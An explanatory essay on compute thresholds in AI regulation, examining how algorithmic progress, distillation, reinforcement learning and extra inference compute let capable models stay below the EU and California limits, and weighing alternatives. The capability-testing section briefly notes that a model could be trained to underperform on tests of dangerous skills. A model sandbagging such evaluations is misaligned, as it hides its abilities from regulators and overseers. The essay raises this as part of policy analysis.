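The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. If the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves every nine months, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model from June 2024 with about 10^24 FLOP thirty months later. This result depends heavily on the nine-month figure, which comes from older research. If the halving took 18 months, the same performance would still require about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

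According to the blog Hyperdimensional, models with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release in March 2023. Training Llama 3 8B took about a 29th of the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, whereas the nine-month trend would have reduced the compute needed only fourfold in that time. Either progress was much faster than the trend or, more likely, the benchmarks overstated how close the small models had come to GPT-4.

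Developers can also save compute by enlarging a model they have already trained. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports savings of 20–76% from this technique, mostly in experiments with models far smaller than today's leading ones.

Heim and Koessler don't regard algorithmic progress as evasion, since a developer who uses less compute with the same algorithms still gets a worse model. This supports using compute to compare models from the same year, but not keeping the same threshold for many years. A threshold may also speed up algorithmic progress. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that it gives developers another reason to look for ways to use less compute.

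### Distillation from a larger model

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distilling a larger "teacher" model into a smaller "student", or using related methods, can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten. One of their examples is Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.

If the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenfold saving would mean that a student of similar ability took 5 × 10^24, half the European threshold. But in another comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models saved only 60%. The student would then take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the threshold. The tenfold figure is more doubtful, because it rests partly on the assumption that compute falls in proportion to the model's size.

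Distillation also doesn't necessarily produce a small model. Kimi K3, if the White House's accusation is right, is a very large counterexample.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating every student model whose teacher model was above the compute threshold. This would close the gap in the European rules, which don't count the teacher's training compute. However, it would also cover tiny students with few of the teacher's abilities, and a developer who distills a competitor's model may not know how much compute was used to train that model.

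### Heavy reinforcement learning

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it and, apart from one small robotics model, no more than about 14% in any case they knew of. Yet they cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute.

A compute threshold can easily miss a training step that uses little compute but greatly improves the model. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and reinforcement learning adds 10%. The total is 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. If the reinforcement learning improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute would, the model performs like one pretrained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

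If reinforcement learning instead uses as much compute as pretraining, the total rises to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That puts the model above the EU's threshold, which applies to cumulative compute, but it would fall below the threshold if only pretraining counted. The cumulative count therefore works well when reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute, but less well when reinforcement learning is effective with little compute.

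Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They use a scaling law in which prediction error falls in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. A 2% fall in error, the smallest they consider reliably measurable, requires increasing the compute by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or about 14.4%. But the law describes pretraining, so it gives no good reason to ignore a smaller amount of reinforcement learning.

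Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, have also weakened the link between benchmark scores and training compute. Epoch AI doesn't infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from their scores, because the usual relationship may not hold for them.

### More computation at the time of use

A developer can also give a finished model more computation for each request. The model might write out a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers from which a program selects the best. Pistillo and Villalobos report that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to run a model can usually reduce the training compute needed by a factor of about 100.

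This estimate starts from a model trained with a balanced amount of data. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with P parameters takes 6 × P × 20P, or 120P², FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP then produces a model with about 91 billion parameters, which needs about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP to generate one token. Pistillo and Villalobos round this to 10^11 but describe it as the amount per request. Their worked example also treats an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 as three orders of magnitude, although it is four.

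The estimate comes from a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI. Gains usually level off after the first two to three orders of magnitude of extra compute at use, but in mathematics and coding, five to six orders of magnitude at use can save three to four in training. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that they estimated the savings from other researchers' experiments, which weren't designed to measure them.

The point at which gains from more compute level off can change. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) doubts that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times as much compute without substantial further research. But it also reproduces results from ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, showing that performance did not plateau as compute increased by a factor of 10,000.

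Cost limits this method too. The table compares two ways of reaching similar performance, assuming the 1,000-fold increase saves the full two orders of magnitude. Both calculations assume H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

| | Smaller model with 1,000 times its usual compute | Larger model in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
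| Training cost | $1.4 million | $139 million |
| Cost of a 1,000-token answer | $0.25 | $0.0025 |

The smaller model is cheaper overall until it has given about 550 million answers. A popular chatbot could pass that number quickly, so its developer would do better to train the larger model. But a thousand answers to hard questions would cost only about $250. The method is therefore unattractive for a mass-market service but practical for a few valuable or dangerous tasks, and a training-compute threshold would miss it.

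### How many models a fixed number catches

These four pressures let capable models stay below a threshold, but cheaper hardware brings more models above it. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled every 2.1 years. At that rate, a 10^25 FLOP run that cost about $7 million in 2024 would cost about $1.3 million five years later.

The table combines counts based on Epoch AI's data with projections from its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The ranges in brackets come from that paper's conservative and aggressive scenarios.

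| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | About 20 | None known | Count |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 | Count |
| Start of 2026 | No figure given | About 10 | Projection |
| Start of 2027 | No figure given | About 30 (10–80) | Projection |
| Start of 2030 | No figure given | More than 200 (61–528) | Projection |

Even the counts are uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. Eight of the models have no numerical estimate, and another 22 might be above 10^25 FLOP. The two above 10^26 FLOP are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 is labelled "Speculative".

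The projections cover only "notable" models and count each new pretraining run once. DeepSeek made R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further, so the two count as one model. A law that treated each released version separately could cover many more models.

Epoch AI's named list stops in mid-2025, so it has no estimates for the closed models of 2026 and can't show whether ten models had passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of that year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that its coverage depends on what developers publish.

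By mid-2025 the European threshold already covered very different models, including GPT-4, which was more than two years old, and Grok-3, which had used about 22 times as much compute. If the central projection is right, California's threshold of 10^26 will cover about as many models at the start of 2027 as the European one did in mid-2025. Both thresholds will then cover more models that are far from the frontier, while efficient models below the thresholds become more capable.

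### Raising or lowering the number

Raising the threshold would reduce the number of ordinary models it covers, but the main drawback is that it would also exempt efficient models. In mid-2025, Grok-3 would have been the only model clearly above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been exempt.

A cost condition raises the compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At $70 million for 10^26 operations, the real limit would have been about 1.4 × 10^26. If prices halve every 2.1 years, the limit doubles in that time. If algorithmic efficiency also doubles every nine months, each operation becomes about seven times as productive over the same period. Models just below the new limit would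 then perform as if they had about 14 times as much compute as models just below the original one.

Regulators could instead tie the threshold to the largest existing run. In Epoch AI's central scenario, 11 notable models released in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, a manageable number to supervise. But a model could then fall below the threshold because a competitor trained a bigger one, without becoming any safer. Developers would also need to know how much compute the largest run used, which companies often keep secret.

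Lowering the threshold would compensate for better algorithms, but it would also cover many harmless models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and it considered only 156 of them notable. Some researchers instead propose measuring "effective compute", which multiplies a model's FLOP by an estimate of algorithmic progress since a chosen year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed way to calculate it and that the result depends on which performance test the regulator uses.

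### Testing capabilities and counting use

Capability tests come closer than training compute to measuring what regulators want to know. Their biggest disadvantage as a first filter is that they give reliable results only after a developer has paid for the training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that small changes in the wording of a question can alter a score and that tests can't prove an ability is absent. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a test for dangerous skills.

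Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute to choose which models to test. Nobody would then have to test a capable model below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model, but it would first need to learn that the model deserves attention.

Counting the compute a model uses when it runs would capture the long reasoning chains that a training total misses. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the extra computation into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 1,000 times its usual compute would then count as a 10^26 FLOP model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* objects that the classification would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. The same downloaded model could fall below the threshold on one user's machine and above it on another's, and its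 developer would not control how either user ran it.

### Rules based on the company

A law can also select companies by revenue or research spending. California's SB 53 does so in part, by requiring safety frameworks only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Such a limit exempts small firms, but revenue does not show what a company is building. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and several billion from investors could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations without needing a safety framework.

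Research spending is closer to the activity that regulators care about. It would include failed experiments, reinforcement learning and the training of a teacher model, with no need to decide which FLOP belong to which model. Its main weakness is that companies can partly choose what they record as research and which subsidiary pays for it. The total could also include work on chips or advertising unrelated to dangerous models, unless the law defined AI research separately.

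Both measures identify a company to supervise, so they work best when one company pays for the whole project. In a training run over the internet, dozens of contributors may each pay for their own machines, and the organiser's accounts may show only a small part of the cost.
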